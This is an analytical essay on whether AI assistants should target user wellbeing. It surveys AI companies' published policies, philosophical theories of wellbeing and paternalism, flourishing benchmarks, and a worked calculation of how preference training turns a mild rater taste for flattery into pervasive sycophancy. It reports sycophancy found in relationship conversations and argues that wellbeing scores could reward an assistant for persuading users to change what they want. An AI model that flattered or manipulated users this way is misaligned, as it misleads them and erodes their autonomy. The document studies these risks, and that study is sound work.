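In August 2025, a few months after withdrawing an update that made ChatGPT too agreeable, OpenAI published *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for*. The company told users it wanted to help them thrive "in all the ways you want", which is close to plain desire theory. It said it cared less about time spent or clicks than about whether people left having done what they came for, and that it was working on measures of long-term usefulness, "not just whether you liked the answer in the moment". If a user asks "Should I break up with my boyfriend?", OpenAI said, ChatGPT should help the user think the question through and leave the answer to them.

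In the same statement, OpenAI said it pays attention to whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, because returning shows that the product is useful. But nightly visits for reassurance about a sister would also count as returning, so this measure can conflict with the others. OpenAI's final test was whether its staff would feel reassured if someone they loved turned to ChatGPT for support. That test relies on the judgment of a caring onlooker, who may want things for the user that she would reject.

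OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) is a public description of how the company wants its models to behave. Under the October 2025 edition, the assistant should think about how to help users reach their long-term goals but must never pursue goals they haven't set. In OpenAI's example, if a user is having a difficult time with a peer, the assistant can suggest ways to approach that person but must not message the peer on its own initiative. The assistant may politely push back on a request that conflicts with the user's best interests "as reasonably inferred from the context", but must then respect the user's final decision.

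OpenAI also says the assistant should assume, unless there is evidence to the contrary, that users have a weak preference for self-actualisation, kindness, truth and the flourishing of humanity. This resembles an objective list of what is good for people, but it is framed as a guess about what they want, and a user can override it by showing that she wants something else.

Users have less say about relationships. A section added to OpenAI's Model Spec in October 2025 bars the assistant from any relationship with a user that undermines her "capacity or desire for meaningful human interactions". OpenAI gave this rule the highest level of authority in the document, so neither users nor outside developers can switch it off. Even a user who decided, after careful thought, that she preferred an AI's company to people's could not waive it. The rule goes beyond desire theory because it protects a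 particular good whether or not the user endorses it.

According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the document's December 2025 update mainly added principles for users under 18, and its August 2026 update covered relationships with teenagers and the handling of false premises, along with smaller matters. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes OpenAI's commitment to optimise responses for user benefit over revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". In the October 2025 edition, the section it refers to ruled out revenue as a goal for the assistant but didn't mention time. The word "non-beneficial" also leaves open who judges the benefit.

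Anthropic comes closer to the philosophers' language in *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026). It asks Claude to give weight to a user's long-term flourishing as well as her immediate interests, while helping people on their own terms. It accepts the kinds of reliance on Claude that a person "would endorse on reflection". Someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it, and then Claude can simply write it. But if she has said she wants to get better at programming, relying on Claude in the same way may not be in her interest. When a person relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude should provide it and also show that it cares about her having other sources of support.

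Askell and colleagues want Claude to be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is, whom people return to because the friendship adds something to their lives. They also consider paternalism and moralising disrespectful, which limits how far Claude can act on its own theory of what a user would endorse.

Under Anthropic's test, whether heavy reliance is acceptable depends on the person. OpenAI starts from the user's instructions and goals, leaves room for pushback, and sets one limit on relationships for all users. Anthropic's approach can accommodate an unusual user, but Claude has to predict what she would think on reflection, often from very little information. OpenAI's limit depends less on predicting what the user would think, though the assistant still has to recognise when a relationship is doing harm.

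Anthropic warns that Claude's outputs may not always live up to the constitution, and OpenAI acknowledges a similar gap between its own text and its models' behavior. Anthropic found sycophancy in a quarter of relationship conversations, which gives some idea of how large the gap can be.

### The quarrel, on reflection

A developer who adopts the endorsement view has to choose between A and B by asking which reply this user would approve of if she were calm and knew the main facts. Those facts would include her mood over the month after each reply, her sister's account of the quarrel, and whether the sisters are speaking again.

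Given those facts, many people would probably choose B, since A praised them after hearing only part of the story, but some wouldn't. A user whose sister had lied to her for years might still want an ally after learning everything, and B's even-handed question could seem to her like a failure to listen. On the endorsement view, the assistant should then support her, without claiming to know more about the sister than it does.

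Railton's adviser, her informed self, would also consider her state. On the first night she may be too upset to think about anyone else's side, and the adviser might want her to have only comfort. By the fifth night, the adviser might want her to hear the question about her sister. Neither A nor B adjusts to her state in this way if it is repeated unchanged for a month.

The assistant has no adviser to consult, so it could ask the user which kind of help she wants. Whether that works depends on how well her answer tonight matches what she would say later. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 70 of every 100 users in her position would endorse B on reflection and 30 would endorse A. Giving everyone B suits 70 of them. If the assistant asks first, all 30 who would endorse A ask for it, but so do half of the other 70, because they are angry and want an ally. Following their answers suits only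 65 (30 + 35). In this example, asking does better than giving everyone B only if more than four in seven of those who would endorse B also ask for it in the moment.

The assistant could improve those odds by asking when the user is calm. On a quiet Sunday, she might say that the next time she brings up the quarrel, she wants to hear what her sister could have been thinking. On Tuesday night, she may ask the assistant to take her side anyway. Desire theorists who require informed and unhurried thought have reason to give the Sunday request more weight, provided she knew what a bad evening feels like when she made it and has learned nothing important since. The assistant can remind her of that request on Tuesday and let her decide whether it still stands.

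## The case for goods that do not depend on endorsement

Suppose the user thinks calmly about the quarrel, learns everything her sister could tell her, and finds that she no longer cares whether they ever speak again. According to desire theory, she loses nothing by letting the relationship go, but objective list theorists think she may still lose something that was good for her.

The name "objective list theory" comes from Parfit (1984), who sorted theories of wellbeing into hedonism, desire theories and objective list theories in *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*. His sample list of goods includes knowledge, developing one's abilities and being a good parent. The bad things he lists include being deceived, betrayed or manipulated.

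Desire theorists and list theorists often agree about what is good for someone but disagree about why. For example, both can hold that deception is bad for people, but desire theorists think this is because people don't want to be deceived, while list theorists think the harm comes first and explains why people don't want it. In practice, the difference matters most for people who don't want what most others want.

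### What goes on the list

The legal philosopher John Finnis proposed seven basic goods in 1980: life, knowledge, play, aesthetic experience, sociability, practical reasonableness and religion. *The Good of Play in John Finnis’s Natural Law and Natural Rights* (2020) describes them as the starting points of all deliberation about what to do. *Vignettes of insight* explains that nobody can prove a basic good is good, because the proof would have to start from something more basic. Finnis expects people to recognise these goods by reflecting on their own experience, such as wondering about a question and finding the answer.

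He also argues that anyone who seriously tries to show that knowledge is worthless must think that this conclusion, at least, is worth knowing. That argument addresses a sceptic who cares about the answer and is less effective against someone who is incurious.

Capabilities are things people are really able to do or be. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum (2020) lists ten, including bodily health, practical reason, play, and affiliation with other people. She wants governments to bring everyone up to a threshold on all ten. The economist Amartya Sen, who pioneered the capabilities approach, uses no fixed list or minimum level, according to Nussbaum's *Creating Capabilities* (2011).

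Nussbaum's list of capabilities is part of a theory of justice, and adults are free to decide which of them to use. Someone who is fasting and someone who has no food both go hungry, but only the second lacks the capability to eat. By the same reasoning, everyone should be able to have friends but may choose not to.

### Why something unwanted might still be good

Parfit borrows an example from John Rawls of a man who wants to spend his life counting blades of grass. The man knows he could make great progress in applied mathematics instead, but he still prefers counting grass. If a fully informed preference determines what is best for him, then counting grass is best for him. Many people think he is wasting his abilities, however content he is.

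A desire theorist can reply that no such man exists. Parfit doesn't think this rescues the theory. If the man would be making a mistake about his own good, then satisfying informed preferences cannot be what makes a life go well, even if the two coincide for everyone alive today.

Fletcher (2013), in *A Fresh Start for the Objective-List Theory of Well-Being*, suggests a test for each item on the list. For friendship, the test compares two people whose lives contain the same goods, except that one has a friendship the other lacks. If the person with the friendship seems better off, that is some evidence that friendship belongs on the list. The comparison has to leave out practical benefits, such as hospital visits from friends or money earned from skills.

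Fletcher leaves knowledge off his list. He suggests that when knowledge seems to benefit someone, the benefit may come from achieving her goal of learning it or from using her mind well. In *Defending the Objective List Theory of Well-Being*, Rice (2013) includes meaningful knowledge, along with loving relationships, achievement, autonomy and pleasure, and holds that these goods benefit people whatever their attitude to them. Rice relies on people's considered judgments about cases. This is reasonable but not decisive, since philosophers who have devoted their lives to ideas may overrate knowledge.

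Competence matters here because assistants can easily replace it. Anthropic's constitution allows Claude to write code for someone who doesn't want to learn. A list theorist can accept that, since nobody has time to master everything. But if a woman let an assistant do all her writing, planning and arithmetic until she could do none of them, the list theorist would think she had lost something, even if the assistant never failed and she never minded.

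### The person who is left cold

Peter Railton, whose idea of a fully informed adviser was discussed in the case for reflective endorsement, also made the best-known objection to objective lists. He called it "an intolerably alienated conception of someone's good" to suppose that a person's good might fail in any way to engage him. If a man has a respected job, many friends and a deep knowledge of history but is indifferent to all of it, it seems odd to congratulate him on how well his life is going.

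A list theorist can insist that these things benefit him anyway. Depression offers some support. A severely depressed woman may feel nothing when her children visit, yet the visits seem good for her. But a desire theorist can explain this too, since the woman would want the visits if she were well.

Fletcher has a more conciliatory reply. He lists achievement, friendship, happiness, pleasure, self-respect and virtue, and argues that each already includes a favourable attitude. Nobody can be someone's friend while feeling nothing for him, so a man who is indifferent to his apparent friends has no real friendships. This deals well with goods that people appear to have, but the disagreement remains about goods they lack, because a woman who has no friends and wants none is still missing something on Fletcher's list.

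Fletcher also points out that hedonists face a version of Railton's objection. An ascetic may want to avoid all pleasure for fear of corrupting his soul, but a hedonist still has to say that any pleasure the ascetic feels is good for him. Hedonists also can't easily complain that the list is arbitrary, since they cannot say why pleasure is good either. But they have only one unexplained claim to defend, while Fletcher has six and leaves open how much each one counts.

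Hybrid theories incorporate more of the objection. Under these theories, a person benefits from enjoying or wanting things that are really good, and neither the attitude nor the good thing is worth much alone. The American philosopher Shelly Kagan calls this "enjoying the good".

Parfit ends with a view of this kind, and uses it to explain why hedonism attracts people. Hedonists ask whether knowledge or love would be worth having without any enjoyment or desire for it. They answer no, and conclude that all the value was in the enjoyment. But that follows only if the value of the whole is the sum of its parts. A rectangle with no width has no area, and this doesn't show that height is irrelevant to area. In the same way, a simple hybrid theory could multiply the two:

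benefit = g × e

where g is how good the thing is and e is how much the person enjoys it. If either is zero, so is the benefit.

The formula handles the indifferent man and the grass-counter, but it undervalues harmless fun. It implies that laughing at a silly video does no one any good if the video has no value of its own. A more plausible hybrid would give pleasure some value by itself and more when its object is worthwhile.

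### Flourishing as a goal for AI

AI researchers have mostly taken their lists of goods from Tyler VanderWeele, who directs Harvard's Human Flourishing Program. *Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing* (Hilliard, Jagadeesh and colleagues, 2025) describes his five domains: happiness and life satisfaction, physical and mental health, a sense of purpose, good character, and close relationships. VanderWeele chose them because nearly everyone wants them for their own sake. He added financial and material stability because it helps sustain the others. Choosing goods that nearly everyone wants makes the list easier to agree on, but it gives no reason to apply the list to the rare person who wants something else.

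In May 2026, researchers from several universities, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic proposed making flourishing a goal of alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people intend. They want AI systems to actively support flourishing as well as avoid harm. Their paper, *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier et al., 2026), compares the field to twentieth-century psychology, which learned a lot about mental illness before it studied what makes lives go well.

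The paper draws on hedonism, desire theory, objective lists and perfectionism, the view that a good life consists in exercising human capacities well. It does not choose among these theories, but argues that flourishing should be "user-authored", meaning that people and communities decide what a system should help them become. One user might authorise an assistant to hold her to her long-term goals, while another might choose one that just follows instructions. The paper contrasts such "consented guidance" with "technocratic imposition", in which someone else sets the goals.

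A list of goods can be right about what is good for people without giving anyone permission to impose it, as Fletcher notes about his own theory. An assistant could therefore use the list to decide what to suggest and leave the decision to the user. But Laukkonen and colleagues raise the hardest questions without answering them: when a system may resist what a user wants for the sake of her longer-term flourishing, and what should happen if its view of her flourishing conflicts with hers.

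### Scoring models on flourishing

Hilliard and colleagues introduced the Flourishing AI Benchmark in July 2025, in work led by Gloo, a company that makes technology for churches and other faith organisations. The benchmark covers VanderWeele's domains as well as financial stability and faith and spirituality. VanderWeele regards religious community as a route to flourishing, not one of its main components.

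The original version had 1,229 questions. More than three quarters had fixed answers, many of them from existing tests of medicine, philosophy and moral judgment. The rest were open questions such as "How can I tell if I am isolating myself too much?" A language model playing an expert in each domain answered 25 yes-or-no questions about each reply to an open question. For example, a reply gained a point if it would strengthen supportive relationships and lost 100 points if it would promote harmful behaviour.

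The score for each domain is

D = ∛(O × S × T)

where O is the percentage of fixed-answer questions the model got right, S is its average on the open questions for that domain, and T is its average on replies to other domains' questions that the judge considered relevant. The overall score combines the seven domains in the same way, by multiplying them and taking the seventh root. This method, the geometric mean, penalises weak spots. OpenAI's o3 scored 74, 43 and 25 on the three parts of the faith domain, which gave it 43, whereas an ordinary average would have given it 47.

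In the first evaluation, published in July 2025, o3 scored highest, at 72. In the latest results, from June 2026, four OpenAI models led the 36 models tested, scoring 83 or 84 (Gloo, *FAI Insights Report*, 2026). None reached Gloo's target of 90, which Hilliard and colleagues admit is somewhat arbitrary. Across all the models, relationships and finances had the highest average, at 84, and character the lowest, at 70.

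The rise from 72 to 84 is weak evidence of progress, because Gloo cut the question set to 807 and rebalanced it between the two scores. Scores have also changed when the questions stayed the same. GPT-5.1 fell from 83 to 79 between December and June, and its accuracy on the fixed-answer character questions dropped from 83% to 37%. Gloo warns that its judge models may change without notice, but that can't explain a drop on questions with fixed answers.

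The choice of criteria matters even more. In *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence Through a Christian Understanding of Human Flourishing*, Skytland, Parsons and colleagues (2026) kept the questions and the arithmetic but had the judges apply Christian criteria, and the average score of 20 models fell by about 17 points. A high score therefore means that a model's replies fit a particular account of the good life, and people who reject that account have little reason to value the score.

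The benchmark also does not measure whether anyone flourishes. More than a third of the points available for an open reply depend on whether it mentions or matches the principles of the domain, and a reply can also earn points for being persuasive. If the assistant tells a lonely man to ring an old friend, the reply earns credit whether he rings, ignores the advice or gets annoyed and stops asking. Hilliard and colleagues acknowledge that finding out whether a model's advice helps people flourish would require following them over time.

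Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues (2026), in *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, tested models in six-turn conversations, which are closer to ordinary use. Their 809 measures cover behaviour such as helping a student reason instead of doing the work for her. Across 48,540 conversations, ten models showed the desired behaviour in 68.7% of the relevant tests and avoided the harmful behaviour in 53.1%. In a sample that human experts reviewed, the experts' majority verdict matched the automated judge's 83.3% of the time. But a language model simulated the users, so the study could not measure effects on people's lives, such as losing touch with friends.

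Both benchmarks assess what assistants write. This is useful to a developer who wants to know whether a model discourages people from seeing their friends, but it can't measure how many friends those people have a year later.

### The contented user

Consider a man who has let all his friendships lapse over two years and now spends every evening talking to a chatbot. He is cheerful. He knows it is software that the company could change or shut down. After two weeks away from it to think, he endorses the arrangement. The chatbot may have helped shape his view, but suppose for now that the view is his own.

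If wellbeing is what people endorse on reflection, his life is going well in this respect. An assistant might check that he has thought about illness and old age, but after that his wellbeing gives it no reason to keep bringing up his old friends. A list theorist like Rice would say he is missing out on friendship even if he never feels the lack. That assumes the chatbot isn't a friend, which most list theorists would probably accept because friends care about each other.

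Surveys might not detect the loss. VanderWeele asks people whether they are content with their friendships and find them as satisfying as they would like, and this man could truthfully say yes. Nussbaum would ask whether he could still make friends if he wanted to. If he has kept his social skills and knows people he could call, he has the capability and has chosen not to use it. But if two years with an endlessly patient listener have left him unable to put up with people, he has lost a capability he was entitled to keep.

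The hybrid view gives more conditional advice. In this invented example, g runs from 0 to 10 and e from 0 to 1:

| How he spends his evenings | Value as friendship (g) | Enjoyment (e) | Benefit (g × e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the chatbot | 2 | 0.9 | 1.8 |
| With old friends who bore him | 8 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| With old friends he comes to enjoy again | 8 | 0.6 | 4.8 |

Someone who counted only the value of the friendship would say he should go back to his friends in either case. On the hybrid view, he should go back only if he is likely to enjoy their company again, and he may be a poor judge of that after two years away.

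Suppose an old friend writes to suggest lunch, and the man asks the assistant to help him decline. On any of these views, the assistant should help if he insists, since autonomy is on Rice's list too. But it could first suggest that he go once. Even someone who cares only about informed endorsement could support that, because the man's idea of lunch with this friend is out of date. If he goes, is bored, and still prefers the chatbot, the endorsement and hybrid views both give the assistant reason to drop the subject, but Rice's view still gives it some reason to bring up the next invitation.

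## The case against making wellbeing a target

The man who spends his evenings with a chatbot asked it to help him write a note declining lunch with an old friend. Critics of wellbeing targets think the assistant should write the note. They think it should answer honestly if he asks whether he is making a mistake, but it should not decide for itself that he needs more friends and then work toward that over the following months.

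On this view an assistant should do what users ask, tell them the truth and not manipulate them. This is different from pleasing them. If the user who quarrelled with her sister asks whether she was right, the assistant can say that it is sorry about her day but has heard only one side and can't tell, which differs from both reply A and reply B.

### Why a developer might leave wellbeing alone

An assistant knows very little about most of the people it talks to, and its training does little to fix this. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) points out that raters usually judge something narrow, such as how well a reply follows instructions. A model trained on these judgments can learn what a good reply looks like, but that is a poor guide to what would be good for someone across her work, family and health.

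Better data would be of limited help, because the obvious measures of wellbeing can be weak. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, 2024), a report led by Google DeepMind, cites a study of people near the end of life. Illness, the obvious measure, accounted for only 20% of the variation in how well they said they were doing.

People also disagree about what wellbeing is. The theories conflict over the man and his lunch, and a company that picked one would be picking it for hundreds of millions of users. Gabriel and colleagues hold that assistants should not harm users' wellbeing, but they take no position on whether assistants should try to raise it above a baseline. Aiming at the wellbeing users endorse on reflection lets the target vary with each user's values, but the assistant still has to guess what those values are.

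Another worry is that rewarding a system for improving someone's answers also rewards it for changing the person. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a woman sees her friends once a month and wants to see them four times, and that a developer scores the assistant on how small that gap is. Helping her arrange more visits closes the gap 20% of the time, while persuading her that one visit is plenty closes it 50% of the time. Training would therefore favour persuasion, even if nobody at the company wanted that.

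A rule against illegitimate influence would have to separate legitimate changes in what people want from illegitimate ones, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that it is not obvious how to do this. Such changes can also be hard to see. Gabriel and colleagues describe an experiment in which people using deliberately degraded versions of a search engine succeeded as often as people using the original, because they had changed how they searched. Anyone looking only at the success rate would have missed both that the search engine was worse and that people had adapted to it.

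Finally, an assistant that aims at someone's wellbeing needs to know how she is doing. Gabriel and colleagues list possible sources, including phone data, wearable devices, income, health and signals in her conversations. In the quarrel with her sister, some of this information would be about the sister, who never agreed to its collection.

The privacy objection is much stronger against an assistant that tracks and optimises each user's wellbeing than against a trial in which volunteers answer a questionnaire after a month. Anderson and colleagues, who want assistants to serve long-term wellbeing, propose opt-in follow-ups of this kind.

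### Soft and hard paternalism

The other objection is that managing someone's life is wrong even when it works. *Paternalism*, Gerald Dworkin's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives three conditions for paternalism: one person interferes with another's liberty or autonomy, without his consent, and only because she thinks it will be good for him. Lying to him and withholding information he has a right to are both clear cases of interference.

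By this definition, reply B is hardly paternalistic, because the user can ignore a question about her sister. It would be different if the assistant claimed it couldn't write the man's note, or told him his friend would be heartbroken without knowing whether that was true.

Dworkin illustrates soft paternalism with John Stuart Mill's example of a man about to walk onto a damaged bridge. If nobody can warn him because he speaks only Japanese, a soft paternalist would hold him back long enough to find out whether he knows about the damage. If he knows and still wants to cross, the soft paternalist would let him. A hard paternalist would sometimes stop him even then.

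An assistant can almost always warn a user, so soft paternalism seldom permits it to do more. Suppose a user asks at two in the morning for a message telling her sister never to contact her again. The assistant can ask whether she wants to send it tonight, and if she says yes, it should write the message. Soft paternalism allows more intervention when someone is too drunk or too ill to choose voluntarily.

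Dworkin also distinguishes mistakes about means from mistakes about ends. If the man wants to keep his friend and wrongly believes that a fifth refusal will do no harm, he is mistaken about means, and what Dworkin calls weak paternalism could justify stepping in. If he doesn't want friends, only strong paternalism could justify it, because it allows others to override ends they consider mistaken.

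The American philosopher Joel Feinberg gave two reasons for resisting paternalism toward adults. In *Legal Paternalism*, he warned that adults treated as children "will come in time to be like children", because they lose the power of judgment when they cannot use it (Feinberg, 1971). Someone who cares only about wellbeing can take this predicted harm into account. He also favoured the idea that a person has a right to be wrong about her own life. If she has that right, evidence that the assistant's plan would make her happier does not settle whether the assistant should pursue it.

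Feinberg's main concern was the law. In *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism*, Arneson describes his position as the claim that harm someone voluntarily risks to herself is never a good reason for the state to criminalise her conduct. OpenAI lets no user waive its limit on relationships, but a company that declines to offer something interferes with liberty far less than a state that criminalises it. Users can also go elsewhere, although that is harder for someone whose assistant has two years of her history.

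Dworkin is more permissive than Feinberg. In an earlier essay, also called *Paternalism*, he argued that Mill's own defence of liberty leaves room for some interference. *Mill versus Paternalism* summarizes him as allowing restrictions that make a person better able to lead a rationally ordered life. Dworkin's encyclopedia entry describes one way to justify such restrictions, on the grounds that people would agree to them in advance, as they might accept a seat-belt law because they know how readily they discount the future. The user who asks on a calm Sunday to hear her sister's side next time has gone further, because she has actually agreed.

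### "As judged by themselves"

In *Nudge* (2008), the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein proposed helping people choose better without forcing them. In a typical nudge, an employer enrols staff in a pension automatically but lets them leave easily. Thaler and Sunstein wanted nudges to make people better off "as judged by themselves". An assistant that ends each late-night talk by suggesting that the user call her sister might seem to pass this test, because she can refuse and may later be glad she called.

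The economist Robert Sugden argues in *Do people really want to be nudged towards healthy lifestyles?* (2017) that Thaler and Sunstein switch between a broad and a narrow reading of the test. The broad reading covers many nudges but no longer rules out paternalism. The narrow reading gives real meaning to the claim that people want to make the choice, but it covers far fewer cases. In the case of the quarrel, a broad reading might count the user as wanting to call because almost everyone values getting on with their family. A narrow reading might require that she already wants to call and keeps putting it off.

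Sunstein (2017), in *'Better Off, as Judged by Themselves'*, accepts that the phrase in his title is somewhat ambiguous and separates three kinds of case. In the first, people know what they want, and a nudge helps them get it. In the second, people have trouble with self-control. In the third, people would be content with the results of several different nudges, or the nudge itself produces the preference.

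Collins (2018), in *Nudging and the problem of context dependent preferences*, quotes Sunstein's example of Mary, whose default is a cheap Bronze health plan and who has no interest in switching. In a parallel world, her default is the more expensive Gold plan, and she is just as content with it. *Sugden v. Sunstein on Nudging, Round 3* (2019) summarises Sugden's reply that preferences that depend on the context can't be used to choose the context. Mary would be content with either plan, so her contentment can't show which one the designer should pick.

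Sugden calls the idea that the default obscures Mary's true preference "psychologically ungrounded". The problem is clearest when wording affects choices. Patients are more likely to choose an operation if they hear that 90% survive it than if they hear that 10% die, and nothing in their behaviour shows which choice is the mistake. *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges* accepts that people construct many preferences as they choose, but defends some nudges using a different standard for what counts as choosing badly.

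Sugden's criticism is weak when a user has said clearly what she wants, as she did on the Sunday. It is much more serious when an assistant talks to a user every night, because many of her preferences about the assistant may come to resemble Mary's.

### What a good assistant does

Developers could avoid judging a user's whole life by asking what a good assistant does, as one can ask what a good accountant does. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that AI systems should follow the standards appropriate to their role, and that the people affected should negotiate those standards.

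In their account, a good assistant is uncertain about what a person wants and doesn't assume that her preferences in one setting apply in another. When a choice is hard, it helps her understand the options and does not "try to optimize that person's life". It respects her values, which can take priority over what she requests in the moment. It also considers other people, so it might try to dissuade someone who wishes harm on others out of anger.

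The role-based view requires more than obedience. If the user has often said how much her family matters to her, a good assistant could mention that before drafting a message that cuts off her sister. The endorsement view would recommend the same thing, but the two views differ in what the developer checks. On the role-based view, the developer can judge the assistant's conduct without tracking how the user's life goes afterward, just as a lawyer who gives honest and competent advice has done her job even if the client loses. The weakness of this view is that an assistant might meet every standard of conduct and still leave people worse off without anyone finding out.

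Gabriel and colleagues consider a relationship with an assistant appropriate as long as it meets certain minimal requirements, and they leave users to decide what more they want from it. The requirements come from four values found in good human relationships: benefit, flourishing, autonomy and care. For example, they presume that a relationship is inappropriate if its burdens consistently outweigh its benefits. They also say developers should not design assistants to create emotional dependence, such as by having them tell returning users they were missed.

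Wellbeing therefore still has a role, but as a floor. A floor rules out some ways of treating people and leaves the rest up to them, while a target ranks every possible reply. With a floor, the assistant can help the man decline lunch without asking whether another reply would benefit him more.

Gabriel and colleagues warn that if assistants only satisfy people's immediate wants, users may miss out on something that would help them grow. They add that not everyone should have to want that. In 2026, Laukkonen and colleagues proposed a higher standard, that AI systems actively support flourishing.

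Another difficulty is that a general-purpose assistant has no single role. *The Code That Binds Us* (Manzini, Keeling and colleagues), a later version of the DeepMind chapter on relationships, describes a young person who is learning to code with an AI tutor and begins to confide in it. *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (Earp and colleagues, 2025) develops the point that different relationships have different rules. For instance, a boss may give an employee orders, but not the reverse. An article in the magazine Stuff applies this to a chatbot that changes the subject when a user says he is depressed. That would be wrong for a friend but might be reasonable for a tutor.

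A role-based standard therefore works best for a product with a single purpose. When a user goes from asking about a spreadsheet to asking about her marriage in the same conversation, somebody has to decide which role the assistant is now in.

### Letting users choose a coach

Anderson and colleagues would let the user decide. They want companies to offer at least one widely available mode that aims at long-term wellbeing, alongside the ordinary assistant. They describe three roles, and the invented replies below show how each might handle the man's request for help declining lunch.

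| Role | What the user is asking for | Possible reply |
|---|---|---|
| Concierge | "Do it" | Writes the note |
| Collaborator | "Think with me" | Asks whether he wants to leave the door open, then drafts it with him |
| Coach | "Challenge me" | Reminds him that he said in March he wanted to see this friend, asks what changed, and writes the note if he still wants it |

The coach must briefly explain why it is pushing back, citing the user's stated goals or evidence. The user can overrule it, change the goal or leave the mode. This answers much of the charge of paternalism, because the user has consented to being challenged and can see why it is happening. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry suggests that hidden influence limits people's autonomy if they would reject it once they learned of it, at which point it would stop working. A coach that states its reasons lets the user reject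 them.

Somebody still has to choose the default mode. Gabriel and colleagues point out that people often accept whatever default is easiest. Users may come to like whichever mode they start with, whether a concierge or a coach who challenges them, just as Mary is happy with either health plan. Anderson and colleagues concede that defaults, labels and framing can steer users even when a mode is optional, and they want companies to audit these choices. Disclosure alone may not weaken a default. In one study of end-of-life care that Dworkin cites, a default was just as effective when people knew it had been chosen for its effect.

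The people who would gain most from a coach may be the least likely to turn one on. Anderson and colleagues do not estimate who would opt in, so the numbers in this example are invented. Out of 1,000 users, 100 keep returning for reassurance and would, on reflection, want the assistant to challenge them. Another 600 would not want a coach, and the remaining 300 don't mind either way.

If coaching is off by default, perhaps only five of the 100 turn it on, since people looking for reassurance seldom ask for less of it. If it is on by default, perhaps 60 of them keep it, but so do 480 of the 600 who don't want it, because they never change the setting. The company would reach 55 more of the people it hopes to help, but it would also give 480 others a coach they don't want. Whether that is worth it depends on how much the coach helps and how much it irritates people, and these numbers don't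 measure either.

A company could avoid setting a default by asking every new user to choose. But people may not know on the first day what they will want during a quarrel six months later. For similar reasons, Gabriel and colleagues doubt that accepting the terms of service can count as consent to everything that follows.

Anderson and colleagues suggest that the assistant could reach people later by watching for patterns such as repeated requests for reassurance or disrupted sleep, pointing them out, and asking whether the user wants a different mode. This would reach some people who would never have opened the settings. But it requires the assistant to monitor people who have not asked for it, which brings back the privacy objection in a milder form.

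A soft paternalist could accept this if the assistant uses only what the user has already told it, asks openly and accepts a refusal. Some people who need help will refuse it. The right to override has the same drawback, because a user can switch off her coach on the night she set it up for. A developer who will not accept that drawback has moved to hard paternalism.

### Approval training steers people too

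Supporters of wellbeing targets reply that if every assistant influences its users, leaving wellbeing out of the target does not avoid that influence. Anderson and colleagues point out that the engagement and retention signals developers already use can shape people's lives over time without anyone auditing the results. Dworkin's entry discusses a similar point about cafeterias, where a manager who puts the food out at random still affects what students eat.

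Critics can point out that training on a rater's choice between two replies doesn't directly reward the assistant for changing what people will want next month, whereas a score taken after 30 days could. This argument doesn't apply to engagement, since a system rewarded for return visits does better if it makes people want to return. It also doesn't help a user much that an influence was only a side effect of training. If the assistant agrees every night with her complaints about her sister, she may turn against her sister for good, even though nobody trained it to bring that about.

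Critics have a better answer if they don't defend approval training. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would have people judge replies by the standards of good assistance, including honesty and respect for the user's values. A flattering reply would then be rated poorly even if the user enjoyed it. An assistant trained this way would still influence people, since those who can always have it do things for them get less practice at doing things themselves. But its training would not reward it for changing them.

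A developer can also measure wellbeing without training on it. It could follow volunteers for a month and withdraw any version of the assistant that left them worse off, without rewarding the model for any one person's answers. This is still optimisation, but it is weak. A single choice between two versions provides at most one bit of information, whereas preference training uses many thousands of comparisons, so the model has far less opportunity to learn how to talk people into giving good scores. The optimisation would become stronger if a company repeated the test for every release and kept only the winners. Critics still have a reason to want such a check, because without it they could not tell whether an honest assistant that did as people asked was leaving them worse off.

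## What training on immediate approval produces

Preference training draws on many thousands of comparisons, so even a mild taste for flattery among raters can have a large effect on an assistant. Suppose raters compare two replies to the user who has quarrelled with her sister. Reply A tells her she did nothing wrong, and reply B comforts her and asks how her sister saw it. If raters choose A 60% of the time, then under the standard mathematics of preference training, the trained assistant can end up giving A about 98% of the time.

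### From a 60% preference to 98% flattery

Developers first have to turn choices into scores. A popular method, the Bradley-Terry model, assumes that every reply has a score r, and that the gap between two scores fixes how often raters prefer one reply to the other:

P(A preferred to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

The odds of A over B are therefore e^(r(A) − r(B)). If raters choose A 60% of the time, the odds are 60 to 40, or 1.5, so A's score must be higher than B's by the natural logarithm of 1.5, about 0.41. The preference model learns this gap from the raters' choices.

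Developers then train the assistant to earn high scores, with a penalty for moving away from the model it started as. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write the objective as

maximise: average score − β × KL(trained model, starting model)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two models give every reply the same probability, and it grows as their probabilities differ more. The weight β sets how large the penalty is for a given divergence. Developers include the penalty because a preference model is accurate only on replies similar to those it was trained on, and because an assistant trained without the penalty may end up giving the same high-scoring reply over and over.

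This objective has an exact solution:

probability after training ∝ starting probability × e^(r / β)

With β at 0.1, training multiplies the odds of A over B by e^((r(A) − r(B)) / 0.1), which is 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58. If the starting model gives A and B equally often, the odds after training are about 58 to 1, so about 98% of replies flatter.

The shift is so large because the penalty at this weight is small compared with the gain in score. Raising the share of flattering replies from half to 98% increases the average score by about 0.20 and the penalty by only about 0.06.

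The calculation assumes that the assistant has just two possible replies, that the preference model has learned the raters' odds exactly, that nothing else affects the score, and that training reaches the best solution. Real training meets these conditions only roughly. The result also depends on the numbers, as changing one at a time shows:

| Change to the example | Odds of flattery after training | Share of replies that flatter |
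|---|---|---|
| None | 58 to 1 | 98% |
| Raters prefer flattery only 52% of the time | 2.2 to 1 | 69% |
| Only 5% of the starting model's replies flatter | 3 to 1 | 75% |
| The penalty weight is 1 | 1.5 to 1 | 60% |
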